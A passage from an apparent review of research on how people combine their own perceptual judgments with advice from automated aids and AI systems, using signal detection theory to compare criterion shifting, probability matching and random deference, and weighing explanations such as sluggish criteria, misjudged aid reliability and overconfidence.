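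The benchmarks for combining evidence are less reliable with faces than with dots. The aid's errors in the dot task were unrelated to how an image looked, but in the new face experiment the researchers made the aid err on the pairs that the network got wrong and those it came closest to getting wrong. If people also find those pairs difficult, the best criterion shift would achieve less than the standard formula predicts, and part of the apparent shortfall would be an error in the benchmark. The comparison with the aid alone would still hold, because a person who copied every verdict would have been right on 95% of pairs even if people and the aid tend to err on the same ones.

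### Advice from AI systems

All these aids were simulated for experiments. *Beyond AI advice* gathers ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people who received advice from trained models. Some participants were dermatologists or experienced endoscopists, and others were members of the public who judged news headlines, reviews or the risk that an offender would be rearrested. Depending on the dataset, the advice was a choice alone, a choice with a confidence level, or a probability.

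People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Since the AI was right in roughly 62% of disagreements, people settled about 52% of them correctly. Flipping a coin would have settled 50% correctly, and always accepting the AI's answer would have settled 62%.

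People still behaved very differently from a coin. They changed their minds in only about 29% of disagreements, and more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. In the paper's signal detection terms for advice-taking, the averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 for telling good advice from bad and a c of about +0.63, a clear leaning towards rejection. The observer with the best criteria in the running example has a d′ of 1.38 and a c of −0.83. That observer has a better aid, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but in most of these datasets the AI was also the better judge and a leaning towards acceptance would have helped.

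The researchers' second benchmark does not depend on a model of the observer. It is a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has seen neither answer decides when they disagree. This procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it was more accurate in all ten datasets. The second person is no more skilled than the first on average, but the procedure does better because the first person rarely gives up an opinion they have already formed.

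Across the paper's 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answer, the explanations produced no clear overall change in people's ability to tell good advice from bad or in their reluctance to take advice. This is less encouraging than what Tatasciore and colleagues found with the two plans, which suggests that the benefit of seeing an aid's reasoning depends on the task or the kind of explanation.

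### Why a poor aid makes people look efficient

If people give an aid's advice too little weight, they should lose more as the aid becomes more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2020) tested this in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved people's sensitivity. However, people made close to optimal use of the 60% aid, and their use became highly inefficient as reliability rose.

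It would be a mistake to conclude that people are skilled at using bad aids. The table shows why, with the observer from the running example (d′ = 2). Efficiency here is the observer's aided d′ as a percentage of the best that a yes-or-no aid allows. The figures are calculations, not results from the experiment:

| | 60% aid | 85% aid | 93.3% aid | 96% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable d′ | 2.04 | 2.64 | 3.27 | 3.66 |
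| Deference rate of the best observer | 11% | 58% | 83% | 92% |
| Efficiency if the observer ignores the aid | 98% | 76% | 61% | 55% |
| Efficiency with half the best shift | 99% | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| Efficiency with a fixed shift of 0.66 | 91% | 99% | 90% | 84% |
| Efficiency with a coin flip | 57% | 77% | 74% | 70% |

When the aid is 60% reliable, an observer who ignores it is still 98% efficient, because the aid adds almost no useful information. An observer who gives the aid exactly the right weight is 100% efficient, but the difference is too small to detect in an experiment of ordinary size. As the aid becomes more reliable, the observer who ignores it performs no worse, but becomes less efficient because the best attainable performance improves.

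Bartlett's thesis, which contains an earlier report of the same work, also gives this explanation, but it mistakenly describes ignoring the aid as the best strategy "as the aid's reliability goes to zero". The limit should be 50%, where the aid is guessing. An aid with zero reliability would always be wrong, so an observer who knew that could reverse every verdict and never make a mistake.

The result with the 60% aid still rules out some policies. An observer who flipped a coin at every disagreement with that aid would see d′ fall from 2 to about 1.17. People who used the aid almost optimally cannot have been doing anything like this, even though the coin flip roughly predicts performance with a 93% aid in baggage screening. So people must defer to the aid less often, or on better grounds, when it is poor. That might take little adjustment. The table shows that an observer who moved the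 criterion by the same modest amount for every aid would still be 91% efficient with the worst one.

A deference rate that rises steeply with the aid's reliability would be a better sign of skill. The best observer defers to the 60% aid in about one disagreement in nine and to the 96% aid in more than nine in ten. To show this skill, people would need to perform close to the best observer with the most reliable aids, but they fall furthest short with those aids.

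### Better aids and harder tasks

In the most recent test in this line of work, *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett, Wickens and McCarley varied the difficulty of the task as well as the reliability of the aid, assigning 127 people to different combinations. Aided performance fell short of the best criterion shift throughout. The shortfall reduced accuracy substantially, and was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult.

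The same criterion shift can lose more accuracy on a harder task, because people should shift much further when they can barely see the signal than when they see it well. Suppose someone has an aid that is right 93.3% of the time and always shifts their criterion by 0.66. On an easy task, with an unaided d′ of 2, this person is right on 93.0% of cases, about two points below the best possible 94.9%. On a harder task, with an unaided d′ of 1, the person is right on only 84.8%, and the best possible figure is 93.3%. The loss is more than four times as large. The researchers similarly explain their results as a failure to depend more on the aid when the aid is better or the task is harder.

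Outside the laboratory, a case that is hard for the person is often hard for the aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects on how much people then rely on it. People who find a task difficult may rely on the aid more, sometimes when they could discriminate better without it. But they may also notice that the aid makes more mistakes on difficult cases, and trust it less. An experiment that varies difficulty and reliability separately, as *Leaving money on the table* does, removes the second effect and so may not predict what happens when both change together.

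One of the AI datasets resembles the worst condition in that experiment. People tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones and were right 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. According to *Beyond AI advice*, people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also followed the AI's advice too rarely. Someone whose own judgement carries almost no information has no sound basis for overruling such an accurate adviser. The dataset on book reviews is nearly the opposite. People were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and they leaned neither towards nor against its advice, which is about right for two judges of similar accuracy. They still needed a better way to tell which advice to accept.

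*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way, but it measured processing speed, which it calls "efficiency". In the experiment, 36 students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses as quickly as possible, with suggestions from an 82%-reliable aid, a 50%-reliable aid or no aid. The researchers measured efficiency by comparing the distributions of response times with and without the aid. Correct suggestions generally did not change efficiency, although the aid helped somewhat on the difficult shapes. The students answered more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, so useless advice took up time even if they were trying to disregard it. When the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random, the aid's reliability mattered less and the correctness of the particular suggestion mattered more.

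The researchers also excluded four students who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong, because they thought these students weren't engaging with the task. The students may have been disengaged, but copying the better aid would have produced the same pattern, and anyone who got fewer than 82% of the difficult shapes right when working alone would have done better by copying it. Excluding people who copied the aid makes reliance on it look lower than it was.

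## Which policy observers are following

When people judged orange and blue dots with the 93% aid, their d′ came closest to the one that probability matching predicts. It is tempting to infer from this how they made their decisions:

1. Participants' aided d′ was about what probability matching would give.
2. For a given observer and aid, each policy produces a particular d′.
3. So participants were matching probabilities.

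Both premises are roughly true of the dot experiments, but the conclusion would follow only if no other policy produced the same d′. In the running example, an observer who matches probabilities is right on 92.7% of cases and has a d′ of 2.91. An observer who instead moves the criterion to −0.57 after a yes from the aid and to +0.57 after a no has a hit rate of 0.942 × 0.933 + 0.666 × 0.067, or 92.3%, and a d′ of 2.86. Bartlett and McCarley's participants judged 100 images with the aid, so the two observers' expected scores would differ by less than half an image. A shift of 0.62 would remove even that difference.

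An average d′ also may not describe anyone in the group. If 91% of people always copied the aid and 9% ignored it, the mean d′ in the running example would again be 2.91, even though nobody was probability matching.

Performance in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* was closest to the coin flip, but people could just as well be shifting their criterion in both tasks, and shifting it less for knives than for dots. In the running example, a shift of 0.25 gives a d′ of 2.42, the same as the coin flip. Inferring the policy from the closest match in performance would mean that people match probabilities for dots and flip coins for knives.

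### Criteria after each verdict

The policies are easier to tell apart if the experimenter calculates c separately for the trials on which the aid said yes and those on which it said no. After a yes, a probability matcher answers no only when they see no signal and also decline to defer, which they do 6.7% of the time. In the running example, this observer says yes to 98.9% of the knives and 94.4% of the harmless bags that the aid has flagged. The formula for c then gives −½ (2.31 + 1.59), or −1.95. The same calculation for other policies gives:

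| Policy | Aided d′ | c after a yes | d′ on those trials alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 2.42 | −0.80 | 1.21 |
| Matching the 72% | 2.66 | −1.22 | 0.98 |
| Probability matching (93%) | 2.91 | −1.95 | 0.72 |
| Criterion shift of 0.57 | 2.86 | −0.57 | 2.00 |
| Best criterion shift | 3.27 | −1.32 | 2.00 |

When the aid says no, each policy's criterion c is the same size as when it says yes, but positive. Probability matching and a criterion shift of 0.57 give almost the same aided d′, but their criteria after the aid says yes differ by 1.38.

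Bartlett and McCarley's participants had criteria of about −0.6 after a yes from the aid. Their criteria after a yes and after a no were 1.26, 1.33 and 1.27 apart in the three experiments. In the pooled data, the criterion after a yes was less extreme than under every policy the researchers could compare it with. The difference was 1.38 for probability matching, 0.75 for the best shift and 0.23 for the coin flip. After a no, the differences were 1.33, 0.64 and 0.21.

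The either-yes rule doesn't match participants' behavior either. An observer who follows it always says yes when the aid says yes, so c after a yes is minus infinity. After a no, this observer keeps the criterion they use without the aid, whereas participants appeared to raise theirs by 0.62.

These criteria rest on few trials. Of the roughly 50 yes verdicts each participant saw, only three or four were false alarms by the aid. With so few, the usual adjustment of adding 0.5 to each cell would move a true matcher's measured criterion from −1.95 to about −1.5, which is still far from −0.6.

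The coin flip comes close to the observed criteria, but its d′ is 0.27 lower than participants'. Changing the rate of random deference would not fix this, because when the aid is the better judge, deferring more often raises d′ but also makes the criteria more extreme. To get a criterion of −0.60 in the running example, an observer would have to defer on 37% of disagreements, and their d′ would be 2.30, lower than the coin flip's. An observer who really shifted by 0.60 would have a d′ of 2.89, almost the same as a matcher's. Participants' d′ was 0.11 below a matcher's. Their criteria and d′ together therefore fit a small shift better than random deference at any single rate, although the shift predicts a slightly higher d′ than participants achieved.

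### A tie between two models

Bartlett and McCarley also fitted four models of how people might use the aid's verdict. All four assumed that people judged the images equally well with and without the aid. In the contingent criterion model, each person had two free criteria, one for each verdict. In the random deference model, each person had their own deference rate, so the coin flip and probability matching were special cases of this model. Best decides and the either-yes rule had no free parameters for the use of the aid.

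The researchers compared the fits with the deviance information criterion (DIC). Deviance is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. The DIC averages deviance over the parameter values that remain plausible after fitting and adds a penalty for flexibility. A lower DIC is better, and only differences between models matter. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 3 to 7 is considerable evidence for the better model.

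| Model | DIC |
|---|---|
| Random deference, rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2374 |
| Contingent criterion, free criteria | 2375 |
| Random deference, spread of rates estimated | 2377 |
| Best decides | 2652 |
| Either-yes | 4120 |

The last two models clearly do not fit the data. The either-yes rule, for instance, predicts a false alarm rate of about 20%, twice the rate participants showed. But the one-point difference between the top two models is not evidence for either one.

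The comparison may have left out data that could have distinguished the tied models. Under the best-decides model, someone less sensitive than the aid never contradicts it. If the researchers had fitted people's answers separately for each of the aid's verdicts, a single contradiction by such a person would have had a probability of zero, making the model's DIC infinite. Its DIC was finite, which suggests that they fitted each person's total hits and false alarms. A model with a free deference rate and one with two free criteria can predict very similar totals.

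Bartlett and McCarley broke the tie in favour of the contingent criterion model because they found it more plausible. The random deference model fitted best when deference rates were spread evenly between never and always, which would mean that people had no common tendency. The contingent criterion model gave average criteria of −0.54 and +0.60, while the best values were −1.19 and +1.19, and the researchers took this to mean that participants were all too cautious. A shared fault seemed more believable to them than no pattern, and it also matched the older finding of "sluggish beta".

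The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the paper compares the spread of individuals in one model with the precision of a group mean in the other. The intervals around the two average criteria exclude the best values, but they show how precisely the averages are estimated, not how much individuals differ. With enough participants, the intervals would be narrow even if some people shifted their criteria a lot and others not at all.

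The even spread of deference rates is also doubtful. The model described the spread with a concentration parameter. A value of 2 means the rates are spread perfectly evenly, and higher values mean that people cluster around one rate. The estimate was 2.00, with an interval from 2.00 to 2.00, but data from about a hundred people cannot estimate this parameter that precisely. The estimate was probably stuck at the lowest value the model allowed, perhaps partly because of the researchers' choice of prior. The model could not represent a group that clustered at both extremes, with some people nearly always deferring and others hardly ever.

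One participant's score is weak evidence of how often that person defers to the aid, because chance moves a score on 100 images by about a third of the difference between never deferring and always deferring. Sluggish beta, the tendency to adjust criteria too little even without an aid, is a better argument for a small criterion shift. Together with the joint pattern of criteria and d′, it gives that explanation a modest advantage.

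### A mixture of shifting and deferring

The tie assumes that each person uses one policy throughout. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, by Tikhomirov, Bartlett, Duncan-Reid and McCarley, tested whether people switch between two. In two experiments, participants saw numerical readings that usually differed between signal and noise, and decided which had produced them. One group had an easier version of the task than the other. According to the published abstract, the researchers varied the difficulty by changing the average readings for signal and noise, but an earlier version gives the readings' standard deviation instead. Either change would affect d′.

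The researchers fitted three models. In the contingent criterion model, the person shifts their criterion on every trial. In the discrete deference model, the person adopts the aid's verdict on some trials. In the mixture model, the person chooses at random between these two strategies on each trial. The mixture model fitted best, and the researchers concluded that people use aids inefficiently in more than one way.

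Suppose the observer in the running example shifts the criterion by 0.66 on half of all trials and flips a coin to settle any disagreement on the rest. Their overall d′ is 2.67. After a yes from the aid, their criterion is −0.73 and their d′ is 1.59, between the 2.00 of someone who only shifts and the 1.21 of someone who only flips coins. A mixture would therefore explain why the dot participants' d′ was a little lower than their criteria alone would suggest.

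The result does not prove that people have two separate strategies. Copying the aid is the same as shifting the criterion without limit, so a person who shifted it moderately on some trials and enormously on others would give much the same answers. A mixture model also includes both simpler models as special cases, so it fits at least as well as either before any penalty for its extra flexibility.

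The task's use of numbers may also matter. Participants could read the numbers easily, but the task was hard because the same number could come from either state. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* suggests that people are more likely to answer partly at random in tasks of this kind than in tasks where the signal is hard to see. If so, the mixture may describe people who read gauges more accurately than it describes people who search X-ray images.

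### One source at a time

A person who shifts the criterion uses both the aid's verdict and their own evidence on every trial, whereas one who sometimes copies the aid can use only one of these each time. Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, tried to distinguish these policies by response times, using a speeded judgement of length and a reliable but imperfect aid.

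Their method compares four conditions, in which each of the two sources is either quick or slow to process. For every moment after the start of a trial, the experimenter works out the proportion of answers still to come in each condition. The test statistic is:

(both slow − only the first slow) − (only the second slow − both quick)

If a person uses only one source on each trial, slowing the aid delays the trials on which they use the aid, and slowing the signal delays the others. The two effects add up, so the statistic is zero at every moment. If the person must process both sources before answering, the delays interact and the statistic is not always zero.

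Kneeland and Houpt found the pattern expected if people use one source per trial in all conditions, including those with performance incentives or early failures of the aid during training. But in the answers themselves, both the aid and the signal appeared to influence people's choices over the whole set of trials. Kneeland and Houpt suggest that people may alternate between the two sources, which resembles discrete deference more than a criterion shift. However, time pressure gives people a particular reason to skip one source, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants could look at each image for as long as they liked. An experiment that failed to detect a real interaction could also produce a statistic of zero.

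Other response-time results are less informative about policy. Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of the proportion of answers given by a certain moment without the aid and divided it by the same logarithm with the aid. A value of 1 means that the aid doesn't affect speed, and a value below 1 means that it slows people down. The measure is based on the assumption that people can stop after processing a single target, so a value of 1 cannot show that they do.

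In a talk on this and later work, Zhang and Yang (2026) reported that inaccurate aids slowed people down, while accurate ones sped them up unless the items within each category were very similar. Probabilities from an AI system made no difference to the efficiency of 12 physicians who diagnosed osteoporosis from medical images. A good aid might speed people up because they copy it on some trials, or because its advice makes their own decision easier on every trial.

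### Advice that slows the opposite answer

Researchers can distinguish those two possibilities by modelling how a decision develops over time. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes the general approach. Each possible answer has its own accumulator, which collects evidence until it reaches a threshold. The first accumulator to reach its threshold determines the answer and how long it takes. A higher threshold makes a person slower and more accurate. Faster accumulation makes the corresponding answer quicker and more likely.

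In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues applied such a model to simulated air traffic control. Participants saw two aircraft on crossing paths at the same altitude and had eight seconds to decide whether the aircraft would come within five nautical miles of each other. Each of the 24 participants made 2,400 decisions over two days, half of them with a 90%-reliable aid that displayed its answer beside the aircraft.

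Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% on comparable unaided trials to 94%, and wrong advice lowered it from 89% to 73%. Correct answers took about as long on average with correct advice (2.08 seconds) as without advice (2.03 seconds). When the advice was wrong, they took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 without advice.

These averages do not fit random deference, in which people would give way equally often whether the aid was right or wrong. If advice matters only when it contradicts the participant, the rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% when the aid was right means participants gave way on about 45% of those disagreements. The fall from 89% to 73% when the aid was wrong means they gave way on only about 18%. Their overall accuracy, about 92%, was also higher than that of the aid alone or the average unaided participant.

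In *Beyond AI advice*, people also deferred more often when the advice was right. This is more likely because they kept their answers more often when their own evidence was good than because weaker judges deferred more. Greater deference by weaker judges could produce the same pattern even if each person deferred at random, since they would defer mostly on cases where the AI was right. But the researchers found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used advice.

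A single criterion shift does not quite fit the aircraft data either. With a d′ of about 2.45 (89% correct), a person would have to shift by 0.33 to reach 94% on trials with correct advice, but by 0.61 to fall to 73% on trials with wrong advice. Someone who shifted by 0.30 and copied the aid on one trial in ten would score close to both figures. So might a group in which everyone shifted but some people shifted much further than others. Averages over 24 people cannot distinguish these two explanations.

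The accumulation model has no separate state in which people copy the aid, yet it fitted both choices and response times closely. It allowed advice to speed up the accumulator for the recommended answer or slow down the one for the opposite answer. Strickland and colleagues found that the slowing effect was between 9.8 and 13.2 times its own uncertainty, while the speeding effect was only 2.1 to 2.7 times its own. The data did not support a further version of the model in which the thresholds could also change with the aid's recommendation.

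That last result does not count against the contingent criterion model, because in signal detection theory, lowering the criterion by 0.57 has exactly the same effect as adding 0.57 to all the evidence. Researchers can distinguish the two using response times, but not from yes-or-no answers alone. In this experiment, people seem to have treated advice as something close to extra evidence against the answer the aid did not recommend, rather than as a reason to decide with less evidence. They still had to look at the aircraft, because slowing one accumulator cannot by itself push the other over its threshold.

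Participants in the experiment had good reasons not to copy the aid. It was only about as accurate as they were, and the reward scheme penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as other errors. Participants knew that the penalty for this error was much larger, but not how much larger. Under this scheme, a person should accept advice only if it is at least five times as likely to be right as wrong, which reduces the best criterion shift from about 0.90 to 0.24. Going by the average accuracies, participants would have earned about a tenth more in the aided blocks by ignoring the aid. Strickland and colleagues expect that people may rely on an aid more directly when they know it is more accurate than they are or when the penalty for following bad advice is smaller.

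A follow-up, *Automated decision aids*, used the same kind of task and model to study when an aid advises people and when it directly triggers their answer. This distinction is close to the one between shifting a criterion and copying the aid. The 95%-reliable aid affected choices and response times more than the 75% one, and people trusted it more. As before, when people answered correctly despite wrong advice, they were slower than on comparable trials without an aid.

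### Tests that would separate the accounts

Bartlett and McCarley proposed the most direct test, which is to compare strong and weak signals. Only an observer who shifts the criterion overrules the aid more often when their own evidence is strong.

Suppose some knives are hard to see and others easy, with average evidence 0.5 and 1.5 above the midpoint, and the aid misses some of each. An observer who uses a criterion of +0.57 when the aid says no would keep 68% of their correct unaided yes answers for hard knives and 88% for easy ones. An observer who defers at random would keep the same proportion for both. To test this, the experimenter would have to mix hard and easy images unpredictably, so that people could not choose a different deference rate for each. Tikhomirov and colleagues gave the two difficulty levels to different groups, so each group could have chosen its own rate.

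Confidence ratings allow a similar test. The person answers alone, rates their confidence, then sees the aid's verdict and answers again. Someone who shifts their criterion should give up uncertain answers much more readily than confident ones. Some of the data in *Beyond AI advice* already nearly fit this design. In the deepfake study, people marked their judgement on a slider from complete confidence in one answer to complete confidence in the other, saw the AI's estimate and could then revise. The researchers reduced these ratings to two-way choices for their comparison, so the test remains to be done. The test's drawback is that people may defend an answer they have already given, which could change the policy the experiment is meant to measure.

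A third approach measures randomness directly by repeating identical trials. Murray, Patel and Yee used it in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* to test whether people choose each answer in proportion to how likely it seems. Their participants, who had no aid, saw a faint white disc and a faint black disc in visual noise, one after the other, and reported the order. Within each block of 300 trials, 50 reappeared later with exactly the same discs and noise.

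If the same hard trial is shown twice, a person who matches probabilities should be very inconsistent. When both answers seem equally likely, they choose at random each time, so their two answers agree only half the time. A person who compares the evidence with a fixed criterion can perform at chance and still give the same answer twice, because the noise in the stimulus is the same and biases their judgment in the same direction. Their answers differ only because their perception varies between showings.

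Three practised observers, who each completed almost 10,000 trials, were more consistent on hard trials than matching allows. The result was less clear for 21 less practised people, who each completed 500 trials. Seventeen of them differed from pure matching in the expected direction, but matching combined with some variability in perception might also explain their responses. People may therefore match less as they gain practice, which matters for aid experiments that last under an hour.

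Nobody in that study had to settle a disagreement, but an experimenter could adapt the method. They would show each image several times without the aid, to measure what the person answers alone and how much those answers vary, and then twice with the same verdict from the aid. On disagreements, a coin flipper would give the same final answer both times in 50% of cases, and someone who deferred at random on 37% of disagreements would do so in 53%. The answers of a person who shifted the criterion would vary only because their perception of the image did. Some regular habits would still look random. For example, a person who overruled the aid whenever it had just made a mistake would give different answers to the same image unless the experimenter also repeated the preceding trial.

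## Why observers shift too little

Bartlett and McCarley's participants moved their criteria towards the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have. Researchers have blamed the shortfall on a general reluctance to move a criterion, wrong beliefs about the aid, too much faith in one's own judgment, and the effort of combining two sources. Most of these causes would produce a shift of a particular size, which researchers can compare with the shifts people make.

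### Sluggish criteria without an aid

A recent experiment without an aid also found sluggish beta. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed people two squares of dots and asked which held more. On some trials, a message beforehand indicated that one side was three times as likely to be the answer, the same odds as after a verdict from a 75%-reliable aid. After messages favouring the left, the median criterion was 0.58, while the optimal criterion was 0.76. On other trials, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The median criterion was then only 0.19, while the optimal criterion was 0.69.

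The result for rewards is more secure than the one for probability, because the messages about probability were correct on only 66% of trials. The best criterion for a cue of that quality would have been about 0.46. Participants received no feedback after each trial and their criteria stayed the same throughout, so they probably believed the messages. But they shifted too little only relative to what they were told.

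One explanation is probability matching, in which people try to give each answer about as often as it is correct. Healy and Kubovy (1977), in *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, gave people five-digit numbers and asked whether each represented the height of a man or a woman. People could see the numbers, so the difficulty was choosing a cutoff. They moved it in the right direction when one sex became more common. Healy and Kubovy (1981), in *Probability matching and the formation of conservative decision rules*, linked overly cautious cutoffs in a numerical task to probability matching.

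Suppose a quarter of cases are signals and the observer has a d′ of 2. The observer needs a criterion of 0.36 to say yes to a quarter of cases. The best criterion is 0.55, at which the observer says yes to only 21% of cases. Matching the frequency of signals therefore leads to a shift about two-thirds as large as the best one.

Matching the frequency of signals by shifting the criterion differs from the probability matching that Bartlett and McCarley used as a benchmark, in which the observer defers to the aid on a random share of disagreements. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* makes a similar distinction, describing frequency matching as ordinary, non-random signal detection with a poorly chosen criterion. In the running example, 93.3% of the bags that the aid flags hold a knife. An observer who matches that frequency uses a criterion of −0.86, says yes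 to 93.3% of flagged bags, and is right on 94.1% of all cases. An observer who defers on a random 93.3% of disagreements says yes to 98.6% of flagged bags and is right on 92.7% of all cases.

Data from Liang, Sloane and colleagues' *Adapting to the algorithm* count against both kinds of matching. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, sometimes with advice from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. On hard trials with advice, they were right about 60% of the time, close to the 58% expected if they had agreed with the algorithm on a random 70% of trials. But when the algorithm recommended "left", they answered "left" on only 61% of trials, compared with 46% without advice. The figure would have been 70% if they had matched their overall agreement to the algorithm's accuracy, and about 84% if they had deferred on 70% of disagreements. The same test was less useful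 with mammograms, because most participants answered "cancer" more than 70% of the time even without advice.

Probability matching may still partly explain why observers shift too little in tasks without an aid. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (Norton, Acerbi and colleagues, 2019), 11 observers sorted tilted ellipses into two categories while the frequency of each category changed without warning. In one version they named the category of each ellipse. In the other they rotated a line to set the boundary before the ellipse appeared. They shifted too little in both versions, but the shortfall was larger when they named the category. Observers who only set a boundary give no category answers to match to the frequencies, so matching could explain the difference between the versions but not the shortfall common to both. Norton and colleagues point out that the difference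 could also come from less explicit feedback in the naming version.

People may also have little reason to correct a small error in their criterion. Bohil and Maddox, in *Category discriminability, base-rate, and payoff effects in perceptual categorization*, found that people came closer to the best performance when rewards fell more steeply with distance from the best criterion. In the running example, halving the shift means about two fewer correct answers in 100, which a participant could easily put down to bad luck.

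### Misjudging the aid's reliability

An observer who underestimates the aid's reliability should shift less. In experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), students classified ships with an aid's advice, learned the correct answer each time, and then estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next ship. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning. The estimates followed the true figure with a lag and did not fully reach it. They also depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right or wrong.

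A 2024 analysis of 240 of these students compared several accounts of how they learned. The most successful builds on the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. In the best-performing version, the person keeps a slow and a fast estimate and uses the fast one only when the two differ by more than a threshold. If an observer with α = 0.2 thinks the aid is 93% reliable, a single error lowers the estimate to about 75%. In the running example, the best shift is 0.54 for an aid with the lower reliability and 1.32 for one with the higher.

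This version fitted best overall in seven of the eight conditions, but not for every student. For 83% of the students, one account clearly fitted better than the rest. Among these students, the delta rule or its two-speed version fitted best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, and an account with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%. Two people who have watched the same aid may therefore hold quite different views of it, which could help explain why some observers use an aid so much better than others.

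Ignorance of the aid's reliability cannot be the main problem in the dot task, because the instructions said it was 93%. But people may know a probability and still act as if it were less extreme. In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, participants looked for a target whose probability and value varied. They shifted too little, and a model in which people weigh probabilities and rewards subjectively predicted their behaviour best. A model in which observers average recent outcomes and pull the result towards 50% also fitted Norton and colleagues' data well. If an observer in the running example pulled the aid's reliability 30% of the way to 50%, they would treat the aid as 80% reliable and shift by 0.70, about half the best amount.

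### Overrating one's own judgment

People who overestimate the quality of their own evidence will overrule the aid too readily. The best criterion is ln β divided by the observer's d′, so someone whose d′ is 2 but who acts as if it were 3 shifts two-thirds of the best distance. To shift only half the best distance, they would have to act as if their d′ were 4, which means being right 98% of the time. Participants in the dot task were wrong on about one image in six when working alone and got feedback after every trial, so few could have believed they were that accurate.

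They might still have misread the evidence in individual cases. Kubovy argued that people set cautious criteria because they overestimate how strongly a piece of evidence favours one answer. When signals make up a quarter of cases, an observer should say yes only if the evidence favours a signal by at least 3 to 1. Someone who exaggerates these odds will think the evidence has reached 3 to 1 when it is still close to the midpoint. Norton and colleagues note that this mistake should make people equally cautious whether they name a category or set a boundary, so it cannot explain the difference they found.

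Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested overconfidence more directly. Eighty students judged from the length of bars whether products were faulty, first alone and then with an aid. The aid was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. The students' own d′ averaged 1.79, compared with 2.6 for the better aid and 1.05 for the weaker one.

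On five-point scales, the students rated their confidence at 3.48 after working alone, and those with the better aid rated their trust in it at 3.35 after training. The difference was not significant, although the aid was clearly more sensitive than the students. They seem to have been overconfident, but a student's confidence did not predict how much they used the aid or how well they did with it. Trust correlated with both the shift after a "pass" verdict (r = 0.31) and aided d′ (r = 0.32).

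The correlations with trust are hard to interpret because they combine all 80 students, regardless of which aid they used. Students with the better aid trusted it more, shifted further and performed better, so trust and performance would be correlated even if trust had no effect on performance.

Liang and colleagues' participants did not overrate themselves either. After a block of hard training trials, in which their accuracy averaged 53%, they estimated how many of the next 100 images they would classify correctly. Of the 147 participants, 102 gave an estimate below their own training score.

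People can also give weight to evidence that they know is poor. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, participants had little or no memory to go on, but they could have avoided one kind of error, which had serious consequences, by following a simple rule. In the first experiment, they still made that error at least 25% of the time on average, even when they saw a reprimand after each one. In another experiment, participants had studied nothing, so their sense of having seen an item before was worthless, but most still relied on it to some extent.

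Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people who are in charge of a task and have an assistant may feel that both should contribute, regardless of which is better. That could explain why their student participants gave too little weight to the better aid but did not ignore the weaker one. The experiment did not vary who was responsible for the decision, so this explanation is a conjecture.

### The effort of combining two sources

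Combining the aid's verdict with one's own evidence takes attention on every trial. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have ignored the aid's numerical ratings to save the effort of reading and remembering them, even though this made them less accurate.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that less detailed advice can be more useful. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve or reject applications and paid a bonus for each correct decision. Some saw an AI system's estimate as a probability, and others saw only whether it was above or below 50%. The yes-or-no version made decisions 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster. When given a choice, more than half of the specialists preferred yes-or-no advice or no advice to the full probability.

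Lower effort would explain the time saved and the preference, but the gain in accuracy may have another cause. A specialist who gives too little weight to the AI system's advice might reject an application that the system rates at 60%. If the rating appears only as "above 50%", the specialist cannot tell it from a rating of 90% and is more likely to follow it. The specialists had no useful information that the system lacked, so following it more often tended to make them more accurate.

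Effort alone cannot explain why people shift too little for a very good aid. Copying the aid takes less effort than judging the image, and in the dot task it would also have made most participants more accurate. If people mainly wanted to save effort, they would be expected to copy the aid more when the image is hard to judge. A preference for low effort could better explain why people neglect the aid's numbers than why they neglect its verdict.

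### Larger shortfalls with better aids and harder tasks

The causes differ in how they change the shift as the aid improves. The table gives the size of the shift as a percentage of the best one, for an observer with a d′ of 2. These are calculations, not experimental results:

| Cause | 60% aid | 85% aid | 93.3% aid | 96% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching yes answers to the frequency of signals | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
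| Acting as if one's own d′ were 3 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Pulling the aid's reliability 30% of the way to 50% | 70% | 62% | 53% | 48% |

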